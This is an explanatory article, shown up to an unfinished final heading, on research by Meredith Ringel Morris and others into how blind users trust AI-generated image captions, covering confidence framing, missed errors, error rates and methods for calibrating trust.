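# Meredith Ringel Morris's studies of blind users' trust in AI-generated image captions

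## Background: image captions for people who cannot check them

Blind people who use social media depend on written descriptions to learn what a picture shows, and since 2016 technology companies have used computer vision software to write some of those descriptions. One tweet asked readers to share their best wildlife photo from a national park, and Microsoft's software captioned the tweet's picture "a bear is swimming in the water". The picture shows two otters floating on their backs, but the caption would seem plausible to someone who only heard it along with the request for wildlife photos.

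MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) used that tweet as test material in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, a study of how blind people deal with captions they cannot compare with the picture. Haley MacLeod was at Indiana University, Cynthia Bennett at the University of Washington, and Meredith Ringel Morris and Edward Cutrell at Microsoft Research. They first watched and questioned six blind or visually impaired Twitter users, then ran an online experiment with 100 respondents. A year later, for *Rich Representations of Visual Content for Screen Reader Users* (2018), Morris, Bennett, Cutrell and Jazette Johnson, of Microsoft Research and Vanderbilt University, built prototypes of more detailed descriptions and tried three of them with fourteen blind people. Morris later moved to Google, where she worked at Google Brain and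 directed the People + AI Research team before becoming Director of Post-AGI (artificial general intelligence) Interaction Research at Google DeepMind, her current post.

### Screen readers and alt text

A screen reader is software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. Most major operating systems include one, such as Apple's VoiceOver or Google's TalkBack. The user moves through a page with keyboard shortcuts or, on a phone, with taps and swipes. *How Blind People Interact with Visual Content on Social Networking Services* (Voykinska, Azenkot and colleagues, 2016) explains that a sighted person can glance over a page and pick out a link, but a screen reader user has to listen to the elements one at a time in a fixed order. In a Twitter app, VoiceOver speaks the author's name, the text of the tweet, descriptions of any emoji, the image's alt text, if any, and the number of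 likes or retweets.

Alt text, short for alternative text, is a written description attached to an image. An ordinary screen reader can convey what a picture shows only through its alt text. If the alt text is missing, the screen reader may announce only "image" or skip the picture. The attribute that holds the description has been part of HTML, the language of web pages, since version 2.0 in 1995. Its designers intended it for people with text-only browsers, or with slow connections, who could read the description while the picture loaded. The specification did not mention visually impaired users until late 1997, according to *It's almost like they're trying to hide it* (Gleason, Carrington and colleagues, 2019), which Morris co-wrote.

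People who post images online often don't write alt text for them. Gleason and colleagues cite an early count in which fewer than 40% of the significant images on 500 high-traffic websites had alt text. Some alt text is useless, such as a file name like "img123.jpg". Social media made the shortage worse because the pictures there come from ordinary users, who may never have heard of alt text, and for years some platforms gave them no way to add it.

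Twitter is the best-documented case. Blind people adopted it early because it consisted almost entirely of text. In June 2011 the company added photo sharing, with no field for a description. For *With most of it being pictures now, I rarely use it* (2016), Morris, Zolyomi and colleagues surveyed 132 blind Twitter users, compared 116 accounts belonging to blind people with 116 belonging to sighted people, and examined a random sample of 900 tweets with images. The share of tweets with embedded media rose from 15.4% in January 2014 to 28.4% in June 2015, and among retweets it reached 42.2%. The researchers judged the image "very important" to the tweet's meaning in more than half of the cases they rated. Only 11.2% of the tweets' texts would have served as a good description of the image.

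Twitter added a field for image descriptions at the end of March 2016 (Brueck 2016, in *Fortune*). Users had to turn the option on in the accessibility settings, and they could not add a description after posting a tweet. Two years later, Gleason and colleagues collected 1.09 million tweets with images over five days and found descriptions on 1,144 of them, about 0.1%. They also reconstructed a day's timeline for each of 94 blind users. The accounts these users followed described images more often, but on average only 4.6% of the photo tweets in a timeline had a description. Only three of the 50 most popular accounts on the site had ever used the feature. The twenty people the researchers interviewed had all written descriptions at some point, but said they left them out when they forgot, lacked the time or did not know what to write.

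Blind users learned to work around undescribed pictures. Voykinska and colleagues interviewed 11 of them and surveyed 60, mostly about Facebook, and found that people inferred what a photo showed from the text around it and from how others reacted. When that failed, they asked a friend they trusted or gave up on the picture. People who do this are already used to treating the words around an image as evidence about it, and they do the same when a machine starts supplying captions.

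### Two kinds of automatic caption

Automatic captions, which a computer vision system writes without human help, reached this audience in the spring of 2016 in two quite different forms.

Facebook chose to caption photos with a list of tags. Before this feature, a screen reader user who came upon a photo in the news feed heard the name of the person who had shared it and the word "photo". With the feature, the same user might hear "Image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors" (Wu, Pique and Wieland, 2016, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Help Blind People 'See' Facebook*). According to Facebook's engineering post on the launch, a neural network checks each photo for about 100 concepts, such as baby, beard, boat, pizza and snow, which the engineers picked because they are common in photos and leave little room for interpretation. Each concept had to reach a precision of at least 0.8,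 meaning that at least four in five photos tagged "pizza" contain one. The software lists people first, then objects, then the setting. It detected at least one concept in more than half of all photos.

The words "may contain" are the only sign of doubt, and they are the same for every picture. Facebook had tried attaching a confidence level to each concept but dropped the idea after user tests. According to Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, participants said that the stated confidence made the system feel ominous or robotic and a little less believable. The team regarded this as a fault to fix, but a little disbelief may have been the correct response, depending on how often the tags were wrong. The interviews had also persuaded the team that a wrong tag could do more harm than a missing one. For example, a user who hears that a photo of a small woman contains a child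 might leave an embarrassing comment. Facebook therefore raised the confidence threshold and omitted any tag that fell below it.

Microsoft launched a public demonstration called CaptionBot in April 2016 to showcase its Cognitive Services, a set of tools for other developers to build into their programs (Softpedia, *Redmond launches bot to caption photos online*, 2016). For each picture, the captioning tool returned a full sentence and a confidence score, its estimate of the chance that the caption was right. CaptionBot turned the score into an opening phrase such as "I'm 98% sure that's" or "I'm not really sure but I think it's". The software used only the picture. Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2018), in *Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind*, point out that captioning systems of the time could not use the text of an accompanying tweet, which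 a human describer would have read first.

Facebook leaves out any guess that falls below the threshold, while CaptionBot put weak guesses into sentences and left listeners to discount them. A sentence also makes more claims than a list of keywords. "Bear, water" would have been wrong about the otters too, but "a bear is swimming in the water" adds what the animal is doing and where, and it sounds like a description by someone who has looked. Designers still had a reason to use complete sentences, because earlier research had found that blind users preferred them to lists of keywords.

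### Why ratings by sighted people say little

Neither company's technology began as an aid for blind people. Much of the work on automatic captioning was meant for other uses, such as better image search, and researchers tested it with those uses in mind. One common method scores a caption by its similarity to what a sighted person wrote about the same picture. In another, sighted people look at the picture and rate its caption or choose the best of several.

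Such a test measures how well a caption matches a picture, but not what happens when a person has only the caption. A sighted rater who reads "bear" under a photo of two otters gives it a low mark, and the error does no harm. A blind reader may repeat the error to friends. The balance between saying too much and saying too little also changes. A search engine that returns a few wrong pictures is still useful because the person searching can see which ones to ignore, whereas a blind reader cannot see which parts of a caption are wrong. MacLeod and colleagues argue that the builders of these systems need to reconsider what makes a good caption when its reader cannot see the image.

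Salisbury and colleagues measured the difference using 85 tweets with images. They asked crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that visually impaired people would find each caption helpful. Each worker answered once before seeing the picture and once after. The average rating for machine-written captions fell from 2.91 to 1.85, while the average for captions that a person had corrected changed little, from 3.63 to 3.74. The size of the drop measures how misleading a caption is, and a test that collects only the second rating cannot measure it.

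The researchers acknowledge an obvious weakness. The crowdsourcing sites were largely inaccessible to blind workers, so the workers were presumably sighted people who were not shown the picture. In a follow-up, seven blind adults asked the same kinds of questions about images as the crowd workers had. This supports the researchers' choice of what a description should cover, but it does not confirm the ratings.

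Newer software has not closed the gap between blind and sighted readers. Multimodal models, large AI models that take images as well as text, now write long, fluent descriptions in apps such as Be My AI. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites evidence that blind and low-vision people are more likely than sighted evaluators to find these models' wrong answers plausible.

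### Over-trust, calibrated trust and framing

Over-trust means believing or relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error also does harm, since a person who ignored every automatic caption would miss the correct ones. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right, avoids both errors. The 2017 paper calls this aim "appropriate skepticism".

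Someone who half-believes every caption from a system that is right half the time has the right average level of trust, but still cannot tell a good caption from a bad one. To do that, the listener needs a clue that changes from caption to caption. The confidence score is the natural candidate, but it can also mislead. Microsoft's software gave its bear caption a confidence of 25%, which was a fair warning, but it gave 94% to "a plate of food with broccoli" for a picture of pasta in green pesto with basil leaves.

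Blind readers can also check a caption, but this is hard work. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a paper about an audio and touch map, lists four things blind readers may do when they doubt a spoken answer: test the machine with a question whose answer they know, rely on touch or hearing instead, ask somebody who can see, or compare the answer with another device's. The first two are little help with a stranger's photo on Twitter. People put more effort into checking when more is at stake. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), for example, would always double-check an AI's answer about medicine. This is sensible, but it differs from calibration, because a person can judge how serious a mistake would be without knowing how likely it is.

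Listeners who cannot check a caption depend on its wording to warn them that it may be wrong, so MacLeod and colleagues drew on psychological research into framing effects. A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to the same information depending on how it is worded. Their example is Theresa Marteau's 1989 research on decisions about surgery, in which some people read about the chance of dying from an operation and others read about the chance of surviving it. A 10% chance of dying is the same as a 90% chance of surviving, but people were more willing to risk the operation when they read about surviving.

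A caption's confidence can be framed positively or negatively. Positive framing states the chance that the caption is right, as CaptionBot did with "I'm 98% sure". Negative framing states the chance that it is wrong, in this case 2%. The designer must also choose between numbers and words. MacLeod and colleagues cite research on health risks in which people overestimated unlikely events when they heard the risk in words rather than numbers, so "a small chance" of error may sound larger than the percentage it describes.

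## Observation: what blind people made of wrong captions

MacLeod and colleagues began with contextual inquiry, which involves watching and questioning people as they use a technology. Three women and three men aged 24 to 57 took part. Four had been blind since birth, and the other two had minimal light perception. All six read Twitter on an Apple device with the VoiceOver screen reader, and they brought their own devices to keep their usual settings.

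Each session lasted about an hour. Participants first went through their own Twitter feeds, saying aloud what they were doing. The researchers then sent them to an account made for the study, which held 14 tweets, each with an image and a caption. The tweets came from trending hashtags and from popular accounts such as Ellen DeGeneres, BuzzFeed and the *New York Times*. Microsoft's software generated the captions, and text recognition software transcribed images that consisted mostly of words. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but lacked important information, and four were completely wrong.

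The researchers told participants beforehand that a computer algorithm had written the captions. They explained that openings such as "I'm 98% sure" showed how confident the algorithm was, and warned that some captions would be wrong, without saying which. They revealed some of the errors only after participants had gone through the tweets and answered questions about trust. Participants' comments on the first pass therefore show how they treated a wrong caption when they knew that captions could be wrong.

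### Two mismatched tweets

Hillary Clinton, then running for president, tweeted that some on the other side might claim "our best days are behind us", and called on readers to prove them wrong. The attached black and white photo shows her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd. The software's caption began with a statement of low confidence, followed by "a man is doing a trick on a skateboard at night". P3, a 56-year-old woman, reconciled the caption with the tweet by imagining that the skateboarder was old, though the caption didn't mention his age. She said the line about best days would make more sense if he were an older man, and that she had seen people in their 90s "do amazing things".

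The *New York Times* tweeted "Why isn't Italy kinder to gays?" with a picture of two copies of the statue of David, altered so that one has his arm around the other. The software described it as a person holding a tennis racquet. P2, a 34-year-old man, concluded that the picture showed a tennis player who might be gay. P5 could not explain the racquet but did not doubt it. He supposed the linked article would explain it, and said the puzzle made the story more interesting.

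Both captions came with a warning, and the software's confidence in them was low. When the researchers reused the two tweets in their later experiment, they listed that confidence as 23% for the skateboarder and 10% for the tennis racquet.

A caption that does not fit its tweet may be wrong, or it may be correct but leave out the detail that would connect it to the text, and readers cannot tell which from the caption alone. MacLeod and colleagues attribute the over-trust they saw to participants' tendency to assume the caption was incomplete and supply the missing detail themselves. This habit is reasonable for someone who reads Twitter through alt text, because descriptions are usually short and many tweets pair text with an odd picture as a joke.

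Participants also underestimated how wrong a caption could be, which gave them little reason to reject one entirely. Before he heard what the *Times* picture showed, P5 said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball. He expected the software to confuse things that look alike, as a person might. P3 made a similar assumption about a plate of pasta that the software had captioned as pasta with broccoli. She first asked whether the picture was fuzzy, and when she learned that the green food was spinach, she decided that the color had caused the mistake.

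P4 described a better rule, which was to trust captions that made sense with the tweet and be less sure of those that didn't. The researchers call this fit congruence. P4's rule would catch the skateboarder caption but miss the one that called otters a bear, because that caption suited its tweet.

### What people said and what they did

P3 told the researchers that she trusted the captions only 50% and never retweeted a photo until her daughter had looked at it. But when she came to the Clinton tweet, she said she would probably "have just retweeted it" as a picture of a skateboarder. She imagined friends asking whether she was supporting Clinton and reminding her that they didn't talk about politics. If the researchers had only interviewed P3, they would have recorded her as a careful user. Still, she was only describing what she would have done at home.

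Participants noticed the disclaimers but made little use of them. P1 laughed at a caption that tentatively identified a tree and said "okay, whatever". P3 made fun of software that only *thought* it saw pasta and broccoli. P5 called the confidence levels the least useful information in the captions, since most people would understand that the captions came from a computer.

After revealing the errors, the researchers asked whether participants would rather have more information that was sometimes wrong or less information that was reliable. P2 chose more information because he expected most captions to be fairly accurate. P3 preferred less, which would make her more confident about retweeting. P4 said that captions "THAT wrong" gave him no confidence, but he still wanted more information so he could decide for himself what to trust. His preference makes sense only if he can tell which captions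 are wrong, and the session gave little reason to think that people can.

Six people are too few to show how common this behavior is. The researchers chose the tweets, and several participants had a background in software or another technical field. MacLeod and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in a lab, but they had little choice because, as far as they knew, no images on Twitter had automatic descriptions at the time. Thinking aloud may also have encouraged explanations, since a person alone with a phone can scroll past an odd caption. The paper quotes participants' reactions but does not count how many wrong captions each person believed. The sessions do show that people who have just heard a warning can still explain away a completely wrong caption. The researchers then ran their online experiment to see whether the pattern held more widely.

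### Later studies of missed errors

Seven years later, Hong and Kacorri (2024) counted the errors people missed when an app identified objects they were holding. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, 12 blind or low-vision people used a phone app at home to identify 15 packaged groceries, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Participants photographed each item, heard the app's answer and judged whether it was right, then went through all 15 items again. When the app was too uncertain, it answered "Don't know", and the participant took another photo.

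The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors, and they did no better in the second round, though they decided faster. They rarely rejected a correct answer. The average participant rejected four answers, about three of which were wrong.

The test was easy in that participants could feel and shake the package, had heard the list of possible items, and knew that their task was to find errors, but it was also hard because some items, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, feel the same. Hong and Kacorri had also interviewed the same people about the apps they normally used, covering 20 pairings of a person with an app. In nine of these, the person never checked the app's output. In six, the person had never come across an error, although Hong and Kacorri point out that people may have missed some. Some participants didn't check because they trusted the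 app, and one said he would believe it about a $5 bill. Others didn't check because they thought errors were easy to spot.

A larger survey is consistent with this. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, asked 86 blind and low-vision users of AI captioning how often they verified product captions with a sighted person. More than half answered "rarely" or less. However, the question covers only one of several ways blind people can check captions.

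People may also miss errors because they blame themselves. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* reports interviews with six people and describes a "self-blame bias", in which users attribute a failure to their own photography and do not question the AI. One participant summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out". P3's question about a fuzzy picture in 2017 was similar, although she had not taken that picture. The evidence for a general bias is thin because the paper supports it with a quotation from only one participant. Participants also described careful checks. One scanned a product's barcode before asking the AI what the product was, and another took three or four photos from different angles and believed an answer that came up three times.

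### How experienced users check

Other studies describe blind people as skilled at catching errors. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in September and October 2023, all of whom used visual assistance apps or services at least weekly. Before the interview, they asked each participant to send three examples of AI answers they felt more or less sure about.

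Participants learned what an app could do by trying it where they already knew the answer. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar did not sell. Others relied on touch and sound. When an app suggested that a package held an ice pop or an ice cream bar, the participant could feel that it was corn on the cob. Regular users also learned the typical mistakes of text recognition, such as reading "dot com" as "dot corn", and corrected them without much thought.

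A teacher in the study faced much the same problem as the 2017 participants, but this time the mismatch led to doubt. Be My AI described a vending machine in the staff room. The teacher had never come across one in a staff room, so they asked a colleague. The description was correct. A mismatch is a good reason to check a description, but it does not prove that the description is wrong. A second app does not always settle the question either. One participant photographed a room with two apps and was left wondering whether an object was a clock or a hat.

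Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Say It My Way*, followed 11 blind people through a lab session, ten days of diary entries and a final interview, and collected 418 interactions with Be My AI. Participants often caught errors that contradicted what they knew. When the app read the expiration date on a bag of salad as February 2024, one participant knew it "couldn't be that old". Another heard that a dog bed cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was really $69.99. The app then gave the right price, but the researchers could not tell whether it had examined the image again or just agreed with the user. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

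One participant repeated questions about colors to see whether the answer stayed the same. This can expose a random error, but not a consistent one, such as a model always labeling navy as black. Scanning a barcode or asking a sighted friend is a better check because neither shares the model's mistakes.

Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users for *More Than Just Access* and found what they call "calibrated skepticism". Participants let AI help draft emails but preferred a person for medical or financial information. One participant received a wrong measurement from the AI, with no sign of doubt, and caught it only because they knew the subject. Dey and colleagues conclude that people are least able to check AI when they most need to, since they often turn to it for lack of another source. Two of these researchers also worked on the six-person study of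 self-blame, and both studies recruited mainly through the National Federation of the Blind, so the studies are not fully independent. Alharbi and colleagues recruited through the same organization, whose contacts may be more experienced with such tools than most blind people.

Diaries can record trust soon after each use. For *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks. Their first analysis covers 60 diary entries by six of the participants, 48 of them with a completed survey. Average trust was 3.75 out of 5. The six asked 80 follow-up questions. The app answered 58 correctly, 5 partially and 15 incorrectly, and left 2 unanswered.

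An average cannot show whether participants' trust was calibrated, even if fairly high but incomplete trust may seem about right for an app that answers almost three-quarters of questions correctly. Individual entries suggest both skepticism and trust. One man argued with the app when it described nonexistent braille labels on the ink cartridges of his new braille printer, while another participant asked it how much Tylenol to take.

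### Error rates on blind people's photographs

How much people need to check captions depends on how often the software is wrong. Garg and colleagues tested four multimodal models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. Of these, 729 were clear, and the rest had faults such as blur, rotation or a product partly out of the frame. The researchers counted a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

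| Model | Clear photos | Poor photos | Photos with several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The researchers left out photos that most sighted workers found unrecognizable, so a person could identify the products that the models got wrong. The best of the four models was wrong or incomplete on about a quarter of the poor photos, compared with one in 67 clear photos. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

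These results make self-blame look less like a bias, because users who suspect their photo are often right about the cause of an error. But blind users often can't tell when a photo is bad, and the model may give a fluent answer anyway. Even when a tool told them that a photo was not good enough, survey respondents were on average only slightly to somewhat confident that they knew why.

Some of the errors they reported were as wild as the skateboarder and the tennis racquet, such as green beans identified as spark plugs, but many were near misses of the kind P5 had expected. One tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, and the respondent's husband is very allergic to peaches. A user can believe such an answer without filling in any gaps, because nothing about it seems out of place.

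### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different methods. Interviews and diaries collect only errors that someone noticed. Hong and Kacorri knew the right answer in every trial, so they could also count the errors people missed. The accounts of skilled checking could all be true even if half of all errors went unnoticed.

The studies also differed in how easily participants could check a caption. Someone holding a package can feel it, and someone in a familiar bar knows what it sells. In the diaries that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected, 88% of interactions took place in familiar environments and 73% involved familiar items. The Twitter users in the 2017 study could check the caption of a stranger's photo only against the text of the tweet.

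Experience probably helps too. The 2017 participants were hearing a kind of caption that Twitter did not yet have, while the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had learned through regular use how their apps tended to behave. But experience can also increase trust. Before multimodal models came into use, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran a similar diary study in which average trust was 2.43 on a four-point scale. The scales differ, but trust seems to have risen as the software improved, and people who encounter fewer errors have less reason to look for them.

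Checking also takes time. Nearly half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product, and most took two or three photos. Few people would repeat that for a can of soup. Blind people also use AI for many everyday questions. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the American Foundation for the Blind that included 368 blind or low-vision people, found that 87% of those who used voice assistants used them for quick web searches, compared with 74% of sighted users.

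Many interviewees said they saved checking for important matters, and medicine is the hardest case to reconcile with this. Several participants in the interview studies said they would double-check an AI's answer about medication or ask a sighted person. Yet more than 45% of the people in the survey by Garg and colleagues said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. These are different people, so the results don't show anyone contradicting themselves. But P3 also described a careful routine, and she would have skipped it for the skateboarder. It remains unclear whether experienced users would do better than she did, because none of the later studies gave them wrong captions for strangers' photos and counted how many they believed.

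## Experiment: does stating a caption's doubt change how far it is believed?

For their online experiment, MacLeod and colleagues recruited 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. The respondents were 34 years old on average, and 44% had a career that involved technology. Only 21% had been visually impaired since birth, compared with five of the six people in the earlier sessions.

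Respondents heard ten tweets in random order, each with its author, text and an automatic caption. As before, the researchers warned them that an algorithm had written the captions and could be wrong. After each tweet, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much the caption improved their understanding of the image and of the whole tweet, and whether it would help other visually impaired people. At the end they rated the captions overall. They also chose which images they wanted to know more about and ticked their reasons.

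Every caption opened with a statement of confidence. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four ways of wording it, shown here for a caption with a confidence score of 80%:

| | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive framing | "There's an 80% chance that's…" | "I'm really confident that's…" |
| Negative framing | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's…" |

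All four versions ended with "a cat sitting on a counter next to a window". For the two groups that heard words, the researchers divided the confidence scores into four bands and gave each band its own pair of phrases.

The researchers also judged how well each caption fitted its tweet. They picked mostly extreme cases:

| Congruence | Caption | Confidence | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|---|
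| High | a bear is swimming in the water | 25% | Two otters |
| High | a cat sitting on a counter next to a window | 80% | Three cats on kitchen counters |
| High | a close up of a sandwich | 52% | Two meager open sandwiches |
| High | a plate of food with broccoli | 94% | Pasta with pesto and basil |
| Medium | a cat sitting on a couch | 99% | A cat on a couch |
| Medium | a table topped with plates of food and Donald Trump | 99% | A laid table with a cutout of Trump's head |
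| Low | a man doing a trick on a skateboard at night | 23% | Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage |
| Low | a person holding a tennis racquet | 10% | Two statues of David |
| Low | a person on a surf board in a skate park | 5% | The text of a poem |
| Low | a horse standing on top of a lush green field | 98% | An alligator on a golf course |

### What respondents reported

Respondents rated their overall trust in the captions at an average of 3.9 out of 5, and the wording made no significant difference. That is a high rating, given that half the captions named a main subject that was not in the picture. Respondents could read accurate descriptions only after they had finished.

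Framing made a difference once the researchers separated the captions by congruence. People who heard negative framing trusted incongruent captions less, averaging 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for those who heard positive framing. They also rated these captions lower for improving their understanding of the image, at 3.4 out of 5 compared with 3.8. For congruent captions, the understanding rating was higher under negative framing (4.0) than under positive framing (3.8), while trust did not differ. There were no significant differences between numbers and words.

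MacLeod and colleagues therefore recommend negative framing and leave the choice between numbers and words to designers. They argue that asking a sighted person about every image would be a burden, so good wording raises doubt mainly where a second opinion is most useful.

They also argue that few researchers had studied how to communicate an intelligent system's uncertainty to users, though many had studied how to model it and some had looked for ways to make people trust such systems more. Even the best systems make mistakes, and a person who trusts one completely may suffer anything from an embarrassing retweet to an accident in a self-driving car. These risks are a good reason to study how to encourage doubt as well as trust, whether or not negative framing turns out to be the right way to do it.

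### How much weight the ratings can bear

The effects of framing were small. The researchers measured them with r, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 1, and values around 0.1 usually count as small. For framing, r was between 0.12 and 0.17 on trust and understanding of the image. Even with negative framing, the incongruent captions, all at least partly wrong, scored 3.4 for improving understanding of the image. That is above the midpoint of the scale, so the average respondent still leaned toward agreeing that these captions had helped.

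The stated confidence mattered even less. Average trust was 2.0 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones. The difference was statistically significant but too small to help anyone tell a good caption from a bad one.

The significance tests have a weakness, because they seem to count each of the 100 people four times, once per caption. The effect size formula is r = |Z|/√N, where Z is the test statistic and N is the number of observations. For the difference in trust between congruent and incongruent captions, Z was 2.59 and r was 0.13, so N was about 400. The average ranks in the framing comparisons, 214 and 191, also fit an N of 400, since a ranking of 100 people cannot go above 100.

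The framing tests treated about 400 ratings as independent, although each person supplied four of them. Someone who rates one caption highly will probably rate the next one highly too, so four ratings from one person carry less information than ratings from four people. The paper does not report how strongly each person's ratings were correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the 400 ratings would be equivalent to about 400/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 160 independent ones, and each Z would be divided by about 1.6. The two results for incongruent captions would then fall from 3.37 and 3.19 to about 2.1 and 2.0, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. The result for congruent captions would fall from 2.36 to about 1.5 and would no longer be significant. The researchers also ran many such comparisons and mention no correction for the number of tests.

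The trust scale is also hard to interpret. It came from the reasons people ticked when choosing images to hear more about, which included trusting or distrusting the caption among several other options. The middle value presumably stands for people who ticked neither. If so, averages close to 2 may mean many respondents expressed no view on trust.

Some of the paired phrases differ in strength as well as framing. For scores of 25% or less, the positive version was "I'm only sort of confident" and the negative version was "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". The second would sound more doubtful regardless of framing. The numerical versions avoid this problem, except in the Clinton tweet, where the paper mistakenly lists a 23% chance of being right and a 67% chance of being wrong. But MacLeod and colleagues do not report whether framing affected the people who heard numbers.

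Congruence was also confounded with confidence, since three of the four incongruent captions had very low scores but only one of the congruent captions did. Negative framing therefore usually put a stronger warning on incongruent captions than on congruent ones, which could explain why its effect differed between them. When the researchers compared only low-confidence captions, the one framing difference they report is that people found the negatively framed captions more detailed. This does little to support their conclusion that negative framing encourages distrust of low-confidence captions.

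MacLeod and colleagues call it ideal that people relied less on captions that didn't fit the tweet, and they also welcome the greater reliance on captions that did. However, some of the captions that fit were wrong, including one that described two otters as a bear and one that described basil as broccoli. Readers who rely more on captions that fit the tweet will believe these errors more firmly.

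All four groups heard some statement of confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether negative framing lowered trust or positive framing raised it. Participants also didn't have to act on a caption. The researchers assume that people who find a caption useful believe it and may retweet it, but P3 in the earlier sessions showed how much what people say about their own caution can differ from what they would do.

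### When the confidence itself is wrong

ESPN tweeted that a massive gator had interrupted a round of golf in Florida, and the software captioned the picture as a horse with 98% confidence. Depending on their group, respondents heard that there was a 98% chance of a horse, that there was a 2% chance of error, that the software was "absolutely sure", or that there was "no way" it was wrong. The negative version in words ("no way") did not even mention a chance of error. The tweet gave respondents good reason to doubt the caption, but every version of the confidence statement supported it. Framing only restates the score, so no framing could have corrected the software's misplaced confidence.

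Newer models can have the same problem. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) asked vision-language models to rate their confidence in their answers about images at different levels of murkiness. For two small models, the researchers tried three wordings of the question, including one that asked for a low number if the image was too unclear. The wording raised or lowered the stated confidence but never made it follow accuracy. Larger models may do better, but a designer who wants to pass on a model's confidence should first check that it follows accuracy.

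Morris treats this as an ethical problem in *AI and Accessibility*, a 2020 viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*. She writes that developers may need a different confidence threshold for people who cannot verify AI output, since a wrong label for a street scene could endanger a blind pedestrian. She calls turning confidence values into information people can act on "an open challenge". Her position is more cautious than the 2017 recommendation and fits the evidence better.

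Morris also discusses what people expect of AI before they use it. Headlines about "human parity" in machine translation, for example, may describe one narrow task but lead the public to expect the same performance everywhere. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates claims about medical treatments, but Morris knew of no similar rules for claims about apps that disabled people depend on. Expectations may partly explain why overall trust was the same in all four groups of the 2017 experiment, though the experiment did not test this. If people arrive with a general opinion of AI, a few words at the start of each caption may not change it.

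### Comparing several descriptions

A single confidence score works better for a ten-word caption than for a ten-sentence description. A multimodal model may correctly identify a bar chart and then misread its highest value, so one score for the whole description would be too low for the first claim and too high for the second. App developers also can't get a usable score from many commercial models.

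In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Meng Chen, Akhil Iyer and Amy Pavel tried another approach, a prototype that automates the comparisons blind people already make between answers from different apps. It prompts three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to describe an image three times each. Another model then splits the nine descriptions into separate claims, groups the claims about the same thing and joins conflicting versions with "or". The result might describe a coffee table's top as marble, glass or wood, with a count of how many descriptions support each. A shorter summary lists the details the models shared, the details that conflicted and the details only one model gave.

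Fifteen blind or low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions tried the prototype on nine images. For each image they heard a single description, a plain list of all nine descriptions, or the combined description and summary. They had up to four minutes to point out claims that seemed unreliable, meaning wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion.

| | Single description | List of nine | Combined and summarized |
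|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| False alarms among all reports | 5 of 24 | 17 of 101 | 13 of 118 |

These differences are much larger than those in the framing experiment, and most of the reports were justified. False alarms rose in number but fell as a share of all reports. In one false alarm, a participant doubted a correct claim about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Nine descriptions also contain more claims to doubt than one, so part of the increase does not reflect people's judgment. The researchers did not count the errors that participants missed.

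The researchers deliberately chose hard images: maps and graphs that models tend to misread, poor photos, and questions of taste such as whether an outfit works. Lower trust is probably an improvement for such images. But the study included no easy images, so it cannot show whether trust would have stayed high for accurate descriptions, as calibrated trust requires, or whether hearing about disagreements makes people doubt everything.

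A single description gave participants little evidence for judging its reliability. Their most common reason for calling a claim unreliable was a lack of detail, which accounted for 13 of the 24 reports. This is a poor test, because the amount of detail in a description doesn't show whether it is accurate. Another five reports cited tentative language such as "appears to be". One participant considered a description of a graph very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although the graph was among the images that produced the most factual errors. People notice hedges, but they also take the absence of hedges as a sign of accuracy.

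Agreement between models can mislead users in the same way. One participant felt "pretty secure" about anything the models agreed on, but models that share a weakness can all make the same mistake. For example, all three models could have mistaken the alligator for a horse.

### How current products express doubt

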